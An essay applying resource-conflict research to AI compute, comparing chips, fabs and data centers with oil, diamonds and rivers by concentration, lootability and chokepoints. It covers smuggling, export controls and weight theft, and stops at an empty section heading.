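# What makes a scarce resource prone to conflict, and how AI compute compares with oil, water and minerals

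## What research on resources and conflict asks, and what AI compute is

Political scientists, economists and geographers study why some scarce resources lead to armed conflict while others, equally needed, are traded. They have mostly studied oil, diamonds, timber, minerals and farmland. Compute, the capacity to run AI calculations, is a newer candidate for this research. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built to train and run AI models. The chips supply compute once a company installs them in data centers, the buildings that house, power, cool and connect computers. Governments now compete for compute and withhold it from rivals, and one government attacked it in March 2026.

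Such conflicts are usually called "resource wars". In *Geographies of War*, the geographer Le Billon (2007) dates the term's popularity to the 1980s, when it described tension between the United States and the Soviet Union over Middle Eastern oil and the minerals of southern Africa. Writers have since applied it to water, diamonds, timber and cod. Le Billon objects that the term reduces a conflict to a single factor and groups together events that have little in common.

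### Four kinds of resource conflict

One such event is capture, in which a state takes a resource by force to use it, as Iraq tried to do when it annexed oil-rich Kuwait in 1990. Another is a civil war that a resource finances or motivates. In Angola, the government relied on offshore oil, which the rebel movement UNITA could not reach, while UNITA relied on diamonds from fields too widely spread for the government to control. Le Billon's *The Geography of “Resource Wars”* estimates that UNITA earned up to $3 billion from diamonds in the 1990s and that the twenty-six-year war killed more than half a million people.

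Coercion by cutting off supply requires no shooting. Arab producers embargoed oil in 1973, and the United States today withholds advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China through export controls, government rules that restrict which goods firms may sell to which foreign buyers. Denial, finally, means blocking or destroying a resource so that an opponent cannot use it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon facilities in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Iran gained no computing capacity from the strikes. Oil came under the same kind of attack in the same war. Iran had also aimed heavy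 fire at its neighbors' refineries and oil exports, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

Oil has figured in all four kinds of conflict. The kinds are worth separating because a property that makes one more likely may make another less likely. For example, a plant full of delicate machinery is easy to sabotage but not worth seizing by force, because the fighting would probably wreck it.

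### From scarcity to the properties of resources

For a long time the standard explanation for resource conflict was scarcity. Its best-known advocate, Thomas Homer-Dixon, argued that growing demand depletes land, water and forests, that dominant groups then seize what remains, and that the resulting strain weakens institutions until people fight. A frequent example is Rwanda before the 1994 genocide, which had land disputes and a growing population. Critics answered that shortage also pushes people to trade, innovate and take up other work. Homer-Dixon himself was explaining violence inside countries, and he argued that this kind of scarcity rarely if ever contributes directly to conflict between states.

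Around 2000 the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler reversed this argument. In their data, dependence on exports of primary commodities (raw materials and crops) predicted civil war. The risk peaked at 23 percent where such exports made up 26 percent of national income, compared with 0.5 percent in a similar country with none. Collier took this as evidence that rebels are motivated by greed and fight where there is something to loot. Researchers disputed the variables and models for years, and the broad category of "primary commodities" did not hold up well. Patterns seemed to appear only when researchers studied commodities separately.

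This led researchers to study the properties of resources. In 2001, Le Billon proposed sorting resources by how widely they are spread and how close they are, physically and politically, to the center of power. He used these two distinctions to derive four typical kinds of conflict: coups, mass rebellions, secessions and warlordism. He cautioned that a resource provides a context for these conflicts but does not determine them. Michael Ross added legality, ease of transport and ease of obstruction to the list of properties in 2003.

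All four are conflicts within one country, and this is the main limit on applying the work to AI. Only two entries in a longer list of cases in Le Billon's chapter name a pair of states, and one of them, Iraq and Kuwait, is listed under coups and state control even though it was an invasion. The statistics also focus on conflict within countries. They typically count a conflict once battles between a government and at least one armed group kill 25 people in a year, so an embargo that kills nobody is left out. The literature is also about extraction. Le Billon's chapter covers oil, minerals and timber, and discusses manufacturing only as a contrast.

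Some of this research should still carry over. Whether a small group can reach a site, or cut the line leading from it, depends partly on physical conditions and not only on who the group is. Findings about finance are less likely to carry over, because a rebel movement may need to sell diamonds to buy ammunition, whereas an established state can tax and borrow, and is more likely to want leverage. Only one of the mechanisms Le Billon lists as linking resource wealth to war fits that motive closely: outsiders seeking future profits, or a hold over their competitors through control of supply.

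### Why value alone does not explain war

A resource's value alone does not explain why states fight over it. Both sides lose something in a war, so both should prefer to agree on the division the war would have produced. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), illustrates this with two states bargaining over $100. If either goes to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth an average of $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

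Let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war, measured as a fraction of what is at stake. War gives A an expected share of *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, so A will refuse anything less. B will refuse any deal that gives A more than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range lies between those two points, and its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, which is above zero whenever war is costly. The result assumes that the states are not risk-seeking and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the second assumption is usually safe, since states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. Oil revenue and chip quotas seem easier to divide than the right to a throne.

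A bigger prize still leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but it makes that range easier to eliminate. If the sum rises to $1,000 and the cost of war stays at $20 each, war is worth $480 to each side, and both prefer any split between $480 and $520. Now suppose each side is slightly overconfident and puts its own chance of winning at 53 percent. With $100 at stake, there is still ample room for a deal. With $1,000 at stake, there is none, because each side will hold out for more than $510. Value therefore matters through its interaction with something else, in this case a disagreement about the odds.

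Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. The first is that they have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is that they cannot trust each other to keep the deal later, which is an acute problem when the disputed resource is itself a source of military power. His model deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who take the gains of a war while others suffer the losses. Both surely exist, and the second kind is easy to imagine where a ruler controls the oil money.

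A property of a resource can then matter in three ways. It can change what a side gains by force. If fighting would destroy half of the $100, war is worth only $5 to each side, and the range of acceptable splits widens to between $5 and $95. It can also change the cost of using force, or the ability to bargain, for instance by making a rival's holdings hard to verify. Denial also fits, though less obviously because the attacker acquires nothing. CNN describes Iran's strategy as countering military might with economic pain. In Fearon's terms, that strategy is an attempt to raise the other side's cost of war, and with it the share that Iran could demand for stopping.

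### Compute as a supply chain

Unlike oil, which comes out of the ground as a recognizable substance, compute exists only at the end of a long production chain. An interruption anywhere along that chain leaves the buyer with less compute. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the early stages. The first is design, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip and produces a file describing the circuit's physical layout. Specialists use this file to make photomasks, which work somewhat like stencils. Other suppliers grow extremely pure silicon and slice it into wafers, typically 300 millimeters across, or provide the necessary chemicals and gases.

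All of these arrive at a fab, a factory that makes chips. There a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines etch away the exposed pattern. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, through hundreds of steps. The most advanced lithography machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

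To become AI chips, patterned wafers usually go to a different facility, where workers and machines cut them up, test the pieces and package the good ones beside stacks of high-speed memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic portion of an AI chip about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before, when the memory is already available. Owning a fab is therefore not enough to produce AI chips. TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, now produces wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume, but crucial packaging steps remain offshore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

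Finished chips go into servers, which are mounted in racks in data centers that use large amounts of electricity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Difficulty getting power often delays such projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life and found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. CEPA, a think tank, lists bottlenecks in chip fabrication capacity, packaging, memory, power generation and grid connection. Several of these are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers perform the step and others could not quickly replace them.

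Whether compute is prone to conflict therefore has to be judged separately for chips, fabs and data centers, much as one would judge barrels of oil, refineries and power stations separately. A chip is small enough to smuggle. A fab is a fixed plant, and whoever seized one would still need foreign tools, materials and designs to keep it running. A data center is also fixed, but its most expensive contents can be moved. Its owner is often a foreign company, so the host government may be able to tax it or switch it off without controlling the models inside.

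### The comparison with oil

Even so, most analysts who look for a precedent choose oil. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer it to the more common analogy with nuclear technology because they find it more useful for understanding trade, natural resources and partnership with private firms. Erich Grunewald makes the case most directly in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, where he argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, controllable, concentrated and useful.

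The evidence for scarcity is that demand for leading chips far exceeds supply, so a flagship Nvidia processor costs three times more, after inflation, than one did five years earlier. For control, Grunewald cites the American oil embargo of 1941, which left Japan short of fuel, and current export controls, which limit China's access to chips, though imperfectly. Large computing clusters are geographically concentrated, and only a handful of firms supply them. The evidence for usefulness is that OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and that models trained with more compute have scored better on tests for over a decade.

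Grunewald also disputes the argument that better algorithms will make compute matter less. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4 in performance at roughly a tenth of the training cost, but developers tend to spend such savings on larger models and more users. Companies are also not selling off their chips, as they would if having less compute were an advantage.

IAPS argues persuasively that compute is valuable. It gives less support for its claim of military value, because its figures cover company budgets and test scores. Scarcity and usefulness are both components of value, which on Fearon's reasoning cannot explain a war by itself. Control and concentration explain more, but mainly why a government would cut off a rival's supply. They do not show that anyone could gain from seizing a fab.

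A reader commenting on the essay in Peter Wildeford's newsletter objected that compute is "not discovered, but made", so nobody will find a deposit of it under contested ground. A country without fabs can at least try to build them, an option that a country without oil doesn't have, and this lowers the gain from conquest. But the reader went too far in inferring that compute would never turn up in a place of geopolitical interest. Skill and capital have gathered in particular places, much as oil has, and one of them is Taiwan. Another reader of the same essay asked for the odds of Chinese military action there.

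A further doubt concerns who ends up with the power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a bloc hosting a meaningful share of the world's data centers could gain something like the leverage of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, since even a single-digit share would hurt others if the hosts could credibly take it offline. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, is skeptical that simply building capacity makes a convincing national strategy, and asks whether the Emirates, or anyone, can become an "AI oil state". The answer may well differ from one property to the next. Seven of them bear on the gain from force, its cost or the ability to bargain:

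- Concentration: whether a resource sits in a small area that one group can control (a point-source resource) or is spread too widely for that (a diffuse resource).
- Lootability: how easily individuals or small unskilled teams can extract a resource and carry it off.
- Obstructability: how easily a small, lightly armed group can block a resource's transport, or, in a wider sense, how easily such a group or a state can halt its production.
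- Territorial fixity: the degree to which nobody can move a resource, so that whoever holds the land holds the resource.
- Substitutability: how well, how cheaply and how soon users can replace a resource with something else.
- Storability: how long owners can keep a resource for later use, and how much value it loses meanwhile.
- Military convertibility: how directly and how fast possession of a resource becomes armed strength.

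## Concentrated and scattered resources

Oil counts as a point-source resource and coffee as a diffuse one because soldiers can guard an oil field but not every coffee farm in a province. According to Le Billon, point-source industries such as deep-shaft mining usually need a lot of capital and few workers, while timber, crops, fish and riverbed gems need less capital and many workers.

Le Billon (2001), in *The Political Ecology of War*, paired this distinction with distance from the center of power, usually the capital. This distance is partly political, so a mine counts as far away if it lies along a poorly guarded border or on the land of a people the government excludes. Rebels can reach such a mine more easily, and the government has more trouble holding it.

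### Four typical conflicts

| | Near the center of power | Far from the center of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Point-source** | Coup (Republic of the Congo, oil) | Secession (Bougainville, copper and gold) |
| **Diffuse** | Rioting and mass rebellion (Nicaragua, farmland) | Warlordism (Liberia, timber and rubber) |

Oil fields need large investments, and oil companies generally deal only with the recognized government. An armed opposition that wants the revenue must therefore take the capital, unless it has a region that could break away. Rival politicians in the Republic of the Congo tried to take the capital in 1993–1994 and again in 1997, when offshore oil brought in 85 percent of the country's export earnings. Le Billon considers the form of these wars predictable, but their course was not. President Pascal Lissouba controlled the oil revenue and should have won the 1997 war quickly, but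 it lasted five months, and much of the army stayed out of it. The French company that dominated the oil sector allegedly favored the challenger, Denis Sassou Nguesso, who won after Angola intervened.

A marginalized region cannot just start selling its own copper or gas, because a big mine needs investors and investors want legal title, which independence would provide. On the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, the Panguna copper and gold mine had supplied nearly half of the national export earnings for twenty years. In 1989 mining consultants rejected local claims for compensation over chemical pollution. Francis Ona, a former surveyor at the mine, and other militants then blew up several of its electric poles with explosives stolen from the company. They demanded $11 billion, the closure of the mine and secession. The government responded with repression and a blockade, and possibly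 more than 10,000 people died over the next decade. Bougainville already had a history of separatism, so copper was not the only cause. The hope of running the mine themselves also cannot explain the militants' revolt, since they wanted it shut.

Farming, by contrast, takes many workers spread over a large area, and no armed group can force them all to work for long. A rebel movement therefore needs their cooperation and tends to win it by taking up their grievances. In Nicaragua, landless peasants supported the Sandinista revolution of 1979. The new government then set up state farms instead of quickly handing out plots, and many peasants, along with the landowners they depended on, went over to the Contras, US-sponsored rebels. This is good evidence that rebels win support through grievances, since the land was the same and only the government's treatment of the peasants had changed.

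Timber and riverbed gems far from the capital can give rebels an income even if they never win the war. A small group can extract them with simple tools and sell them across a nearby border. When Charles Taylor launched a rebellion in Liberia in 1989, his first target was the capital, Monrovia. International troops kept his forces out of the presidential palace, and he fell back on ruling "Greater Liberia", a territory that drew its income from timber, rubber and the port of Buchanan. In this case, the resources explain why a failed bid for power became a long war better than they explain why the rebellion began.

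### Diamonds, oil and rivers as tests

Diamonds are a good test of the scheme because they can belong to either class. They reach the surface in volcanic pipes, narrow columns of rock that companies mine by digging deep. Erosion washes some out and scatters them along riverbeds. Le Billon rates rebels' ability to mine riverbed gems as high and their ability to mine pipe diamonds as low, although a kilogram from either source could fetch $500,000 in the 1990s. Since the value is the same, the difference must come from the geology and the equipment it demands. These ratings are expert judgments, based partly on an interview at the campaign group Global Witness, rather than a count of wars. Angola still supports them, since it appears twice in Le Billon's list of cases, once for a secessionist movement in the oil-rich enclave of Cabinda and once for warlordism over diamonds. It therefore makes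 sense to classify each deposit separately rather than the commodity or the country as a whole.

Distance from the center of power is a weaker concept. Oil usually lies far from the capital, yet the Congolese fields count as near because the government firmly controls them. Colombian oil also counts as near and is therefore listed under coups and state control, although the country's best-known rebels, the FARC, fought in the countryside for decades. If nearness is partly political, a researcher may judge it after learning what kind of conflict broke out, and the scheme will then fit almost any conflict. Le Billon's caution that resources do not determine conflicts makes the scheme less likely to be wrong but also harder to refute.

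A river that crosses several states fits none of the four boxes. Rain falls over a large basin and farmers draw water along the length of the river, so both the source and the use are diffuse, but a dam gathers the flow at one point. Ethiopia has built such a dam on the Blue Nile, whose water flows on through Sudan to Egypt. Egypt could not secure that water through a coup in Cairo or the secession of a province. Control depends on which country is upstream, and a scheme built around one country and its capital leaves that out. Position also matters for compute, since a company late in the supply chain depends on every company before it.

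### Three meanings of "concentrated"

A resource can be concentrated in one place, in one owner's hands or at one chokepoint. For an oil field run by a national company, these largely coincide, because whoever holds the land has the wells and oil to sell. With compute they are separate, so several companies can each have partial control. At least four do in the case of Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee. SpaceXAI owns it and Anthropic uses it, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia designed its chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

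The same split appears among countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records which ones each country occupies. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through production on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of connection by itself establishes government control. Governments seem to negotiate with this in mind. According to CEPA, when Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the talks covered where the capacity would be, who would operate it and what obligations would come with access.

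### How concentrated each layer is

The supply chain for AI compute is most concentrated in its early stages. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Taiwan's own share of production is a little lower because TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, but companies still package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to a Chinese-language news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

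High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* lists SK Hynix, TSMC and ASML among the foreign companies that new American chip factories still depend on. Memory is also China's greatest vulnerability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 percent if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

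Chip design is less concentrated, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, is challenging Nvidia's lead. The usual unit for comparing chips is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. This loosens Nvidia's hold on the market but not TSMC's, because TSMC makes Google's chips too.

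In May 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in large AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Commentators on the race between countries often cite these figures as shares of all AI compute. A newer Epoch AI count, published in October 2026, is based on customs records for chips. By that count, 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two methods differ too much for the drop from 15 to 10 percent to prove that China has fallen behind. The newer count does show the American share rising, to 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

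China's share also depends heavily on how it is measured. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. Its share is smaller still by ownership, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes all of these figures uncertain. The United States has 5,427 data centers, or 45 percent of the world total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, but this count understates its share of computing power.

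Within the United States, compute is spread over many sites, a few of them enormous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks data centers by the power available to their computing hardware. In November 2026 the largest was the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene about 824. About four in five such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three is far from certain. The US lead over China is not in doubt, since Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

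Yet no small group of data centers holds most of the world's AI compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest, three of which are in China, hold roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. The actual share may be lower because the list includes sites still under construction.

Minerals are similarly concentrated, this time in China, which has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Oil is far more scattered.

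| What | Largest holder | Share | Concentrated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | All | One company |
| Making of leading AI chips | TSMC | Almost all (Stanford HAI) | One company, mostly in one place |
| Packaging of advanced AI chips | Taiwan | Nearly all (何) | One place |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | Three companies |
| Design of AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia | Over 60 percent (Stanford HAI) | One company |
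| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 percent (Epoch AI) | Five companies |
| Location of AI compute acquired since 2022 | United States | 72 percent (Epoch AI) | One country, many sites |
| Rare earths for chipmaking | China | About 90 percent (Ruberry) | One country |
| Oil production | United States | Roughly a fifth | Many countries |

### Many chokepoints, no single point of capture

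*If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a traditional embargo is harder to impose on compute than on oil, although the shares above might suggest that compute is easier to corner. According to the analysis, compute, unlike oil, has no single geographic point of capture, but it depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers, and is open to more limited pressure at each of them.

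The contrast is wrong about the world's oil supply. Nobody could capture most of the world's oil in one place either, and every layer of compute in the table is more concentrated than oil production. The contrast does hold for what a captor gets. An army that takes an oil field and a port has something it can sell, but if it takes a fab, it has only one part of a supply chain whose other parts are in the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States.

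Adding chokepoints makes a resource harder to capture and easier to deny to others. Suppose a product needs four steps in four countries, and an attacker has an even chance of gaining control of each step, independently of the others. To use the product, the attacker must control all four steps, and the chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6 percent. If the attacker only wants to stop production and has an even chance of halting each step, the chance of halting at least one is 1 − 1/16, or about 94 percent. For a resource that needs only one step, both chances would be 50 percent. These odds are invented, and real steps are not independent, since a war over Taiwan would hit fabrication and packaging together, but the direction of the result does not depend on the exact numbers.

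CSIS is less convincing on embargoes, because Huawei's position suggests that withholding a single input, foreign memory, can hold back a whole national industry. The spread of chokepoints does change who can impose an embargo. The US government owns neither ASML nor SK Hynix, so it needs the Dutch and South Korean governments to cooperate, or enough leverage to make them. China has its own leverage through rare earths, and Ruberry notes that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China.

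### Training across several sites

Data centers could become less concentrated if companies trained a model in several places at once. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Groups of chips each use part of the data to calculate how the parameters should change, then combine their results before the next step. This exchange is quick inside one building and slower between distant ones, which gives companies a reason to build very large sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI notes that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

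Engineers can get around the delay by laying fast links between sites or by combining results less often. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across more than one data center in 2023. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so a "single" site may also be spread out.

Splitting up a site spreads compute out in space but leaves its ownership and chokepoints unchanged, so compute would still not be diffuse in the way coffee is. Suppose a company replaces one 1,000-megawatt site with four 250-megawatt sites. An enemy that destroys one of them now removes a quarter of the capacity instead of all of it. But each site is still an expensive, fenced plant with a small staff, and the same company owns all four and buys the same chips for them. The training run also depends on the links between the sites, so cutting a link could interrupt it. Answering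 users' requests is easier to spread than training, because separate sites can handle separate requests without waiting for one another.

### Distance between states

Le Billon measures distance from a capital because rebels and their government compete for the same country. Rival states have two capitals, so the measure needs changing. Physical distance from the owner's capital clearly matters little. Northern Virginia, next to Washington, has one of the world's greatest concentrations of data centers, according to TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers*, but that makes them no more contested than the ones in Texas. A better measure is relative. A site is near for a state that can defend it and enforce its laws there, and far for a state that depends on it but would arrive late if a rival attacked. (The site's distance from an international border is a separate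 matter.)

Fabs are a point-source resource, and the most advanced ones are concentrated in both location and ownership and act as a chokepoint. They are close to Taiwan's government and less than 200 kilometers from China's coast, but far from the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. In Le Billon's scheme, taking over the state is the way to gain a point-source resource near the capital, and the closest interstate parallel is Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. The parallel is limited because a fab is worth little without the rest of the supply chain. Any interruption would also seriously harm China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

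AI chips start out concentrated in a few Taiwanese packaging plants. They spread out physically once companies sell them, but five companies own most of them. The scheme would predict warlordism for a scattered resource far from the capital, but a warlord could do little with AI chips except sell them, because they need power, cooling and software to produce anything.

Data centers concentrate computing power at many separate sites. Most of that power is in the United States, where few states could reach it with conventional weapons, and the sites employ too few people to give rise to anything like a peasant rebellion. Data centers in the Gulf are close to Iran and far from the United States, whose companies own much of the equipment. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", under which a foreign government or company would keep its own laws over data and systems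 in the host country. Such an arrangement could bring Gulf data centers legally closer to the United States without changing their physical location. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

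## Resources that can be carried off

Rebels who seize a riverbed containing diamonds can set people to work with shovels and sieves and have stones to sell within days, but rebels who seize an oil field usually cannot sell the oil. In *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds* (2003), Michael Ross defines a resource's lootability as how easily individuals or small unskilled teams can extract and transport it. Riverbed gems, timber, crops and drugs are easy to loot, while oil, gas and minerals from deep shafts are hard to loot.

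In Ross's mechanism, the type of resource determines who gets paid. The companies that run oil wells and deep mines pay the recognized government, but whoever holds a riverbed collects from its diggers. Suppose a government earns $10 million a month and a rebel movement earns $4 million, and the government then loses a site that brings in $3 million. If the site is an oil field, the rebels gain nothing from it and the government's lead shrinks from $6 million to $3 million. If it is a riverbed, the rebels collect the $3 million and the lead disappears. In general, losing an unlootable site that earns *R* reduces the government's lead by *R*, while losing a lootable one reduces it by 2*R*.

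The doubling is an upper limit, because rebels sell at a discount to traders who take a risk in buying from them. If they keep a fraction *f* of what the site used to earn, the shift is (1 + *f*)*R*. That fraction depends on the looter as well as the resource. Islamic State sold oil from captured fields in Syria and Iraq, reportedly for more than $1 million a day at its height. It could do this because it governed territory, kept engineers at work and had buyers nearby. Oil is unlootable by Ross's definition because a small unskilled team can't extract it.

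### How the idea has fared

Ross counted eighteen diamond-producing countries in the 1990s, five of which had civil wars. Four of those wars were in the eight countries that produced riverbed diamonds. He treated the pattern as suggestive because there were so few cases. If the five wars had been distributed at random among the eighteen countries, four or more would have fallen in the riverbed group about 9 percent of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation. Poverty is another, since it is associated with both hand digging and civil war.

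Päivi Lujala, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Elisabeth Gilmore ran a larger test in *A Diamond Curse?* (2005), using a new database of diamond deposits. After controlling for the usual predictors of civil war, they found that riverbed diamonds raised the risk of ethnic war but not of other kinds, while pipe diamonds were associated with a lower risk of ethnic war. The effect of diamonds was much stronger after the Cold War. That fits Ross's mechanism, because rebels who had lost superpower funding needed another source of money.

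Lujala's later study of resource location, *The Spoils of Nature* (2010), is harder to reconcile with it. Conflicts lasted about twice as long when the fighting zone contained gemstones or petroleum, but oil and gas reserves had a similar effect even where production had not begun and rebels could not have used the oil to finance a war.

In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (2005), James Fearon found that Collier and Hoeffler's result linking such exports to civil war was fragile, and that oil accounted for much of the link that remained. He doubted that oil helps rebels get started. He thought it more likely that oil producers have weaker states than other countries at the same level of income, and that oil makes control of the state or region a tempting prize. But he had found earlier that civil wars last longer when rebels fund themselves with contraband such as opium or diamonds.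 Whether a resource can be looted seems to better explain how rebels keep fighting than why they start.

Richard Snyder objected on different grounds in *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (2006), pointing out that such goods have paid for order as well as collapse, depending on who controls extraction. Sierra Leone's rulers lost the income from riverbed diamonds, and the state fell apart in the 1990s. In the same decade Burma, whose opium was just as easy to carry, became more stable because the military government let traffickers and former insurgents invest in legal business in return for peace and a share of the proceeds. Snyder's account can explain why half of Ross's riverbed producers had no civil war, which geology cannot. It remains unclear whether such bargains produce order or whether only fairly strong governments can strike them.

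### What an AI chip is worth by weight

Value per kilogram is a rough guide to how much a small team can carry off. The AI chip price is based on imports by Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that is the largest disputed customer in Southeast Asia. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. That is about $33,800 per chip, including its share of the server, or $270,000 for an eight-chip server. The diamond price below is Le Billon's for the 1990s. The other prices are round figures for the mid-2020s, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

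| Good | Price | Weight | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough diamonds | $100 a carat | 0.2 grams | 500,000 |
| Gold | $4,000 a troy ounce | 31.1 grams | 129,000 |
| AI chip on a plug-in card | $30,000 | 1.2 kilograms | 25,000 |
| Server with eight AI chips | $270,000 | 130 kilograms | 2,100 |
| Tantalum ore, 30 percent oxide at $200 a kilogram | $60 | 1 kilogram | 60 |
| Crude oil | $70 a barrel | 136 kilograms | 0.51 |

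Sixteen AI cards worth nearly half a million dollars fit in a backpack, so chips are much closer to gold than to oil in value for their weight. But most AI chips travel in servers, which take a truck and a pallet jack to move, and the units are getting heavier. Nvidia's Blackwell racks hold 72 chips and weigh about 1.4 tonnes.

Chips also meet only half of Ross's test. They are easy to transport, but unskilled workers can't extract them, because they are found only in factories, warehouses, trucks and data centers. A gang that seizes a truck gets one truckload, rather than the years of income it would get from seizing a riverbed.

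### Stealing, smuggling, renting and copying

Few outright thefts of AI chips are publicly known. Thieves have stolen related but cheaper hardware, such as the truckload of gaming graphics cards that the American firm EVGA lost on its way to southern California in October 2021. Ross's doubling applies in full to theft if the thief can use the goods, because the owner loses exactly what the thief gains.

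Smuggling is different because the manufacturer gets paid. Someone buys the chips lawfully, or seems to, and then sends them to a destination that American export controls prohibit. The seller's country loses no hardware it had meant to keep, so the balance shifts by roughly *R*. It shifts by more when chips are scarce, because each chip that goes to China then leaves one fewer for other customers.

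Chips that are rented remotely don't move at all. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Senators had come to see it as part of the same problem. In the opening statements in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, grouped remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand with smuggling.

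By then the law had changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies from listed countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the list includes China, counting Hong Kong. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. Rented chips would make poor loot even without the rule, because their owner can cut the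 customer off.

A thief can copy a trained AI model without taking any hardware. The model consists of its parameters, also called weights, and a trillion of them stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. In March 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. If a model cost $100 million to train and the drive holding it weighs 50 grams, the stolen weights cost $2 billion per kilogram to produce. However, the owner still has the original, and the thief needs chips to run the copy. Stealing weights therefore saves the thief the compute needed for training and makes any smuggled or rented chips more useful.

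### How many chips have reached China

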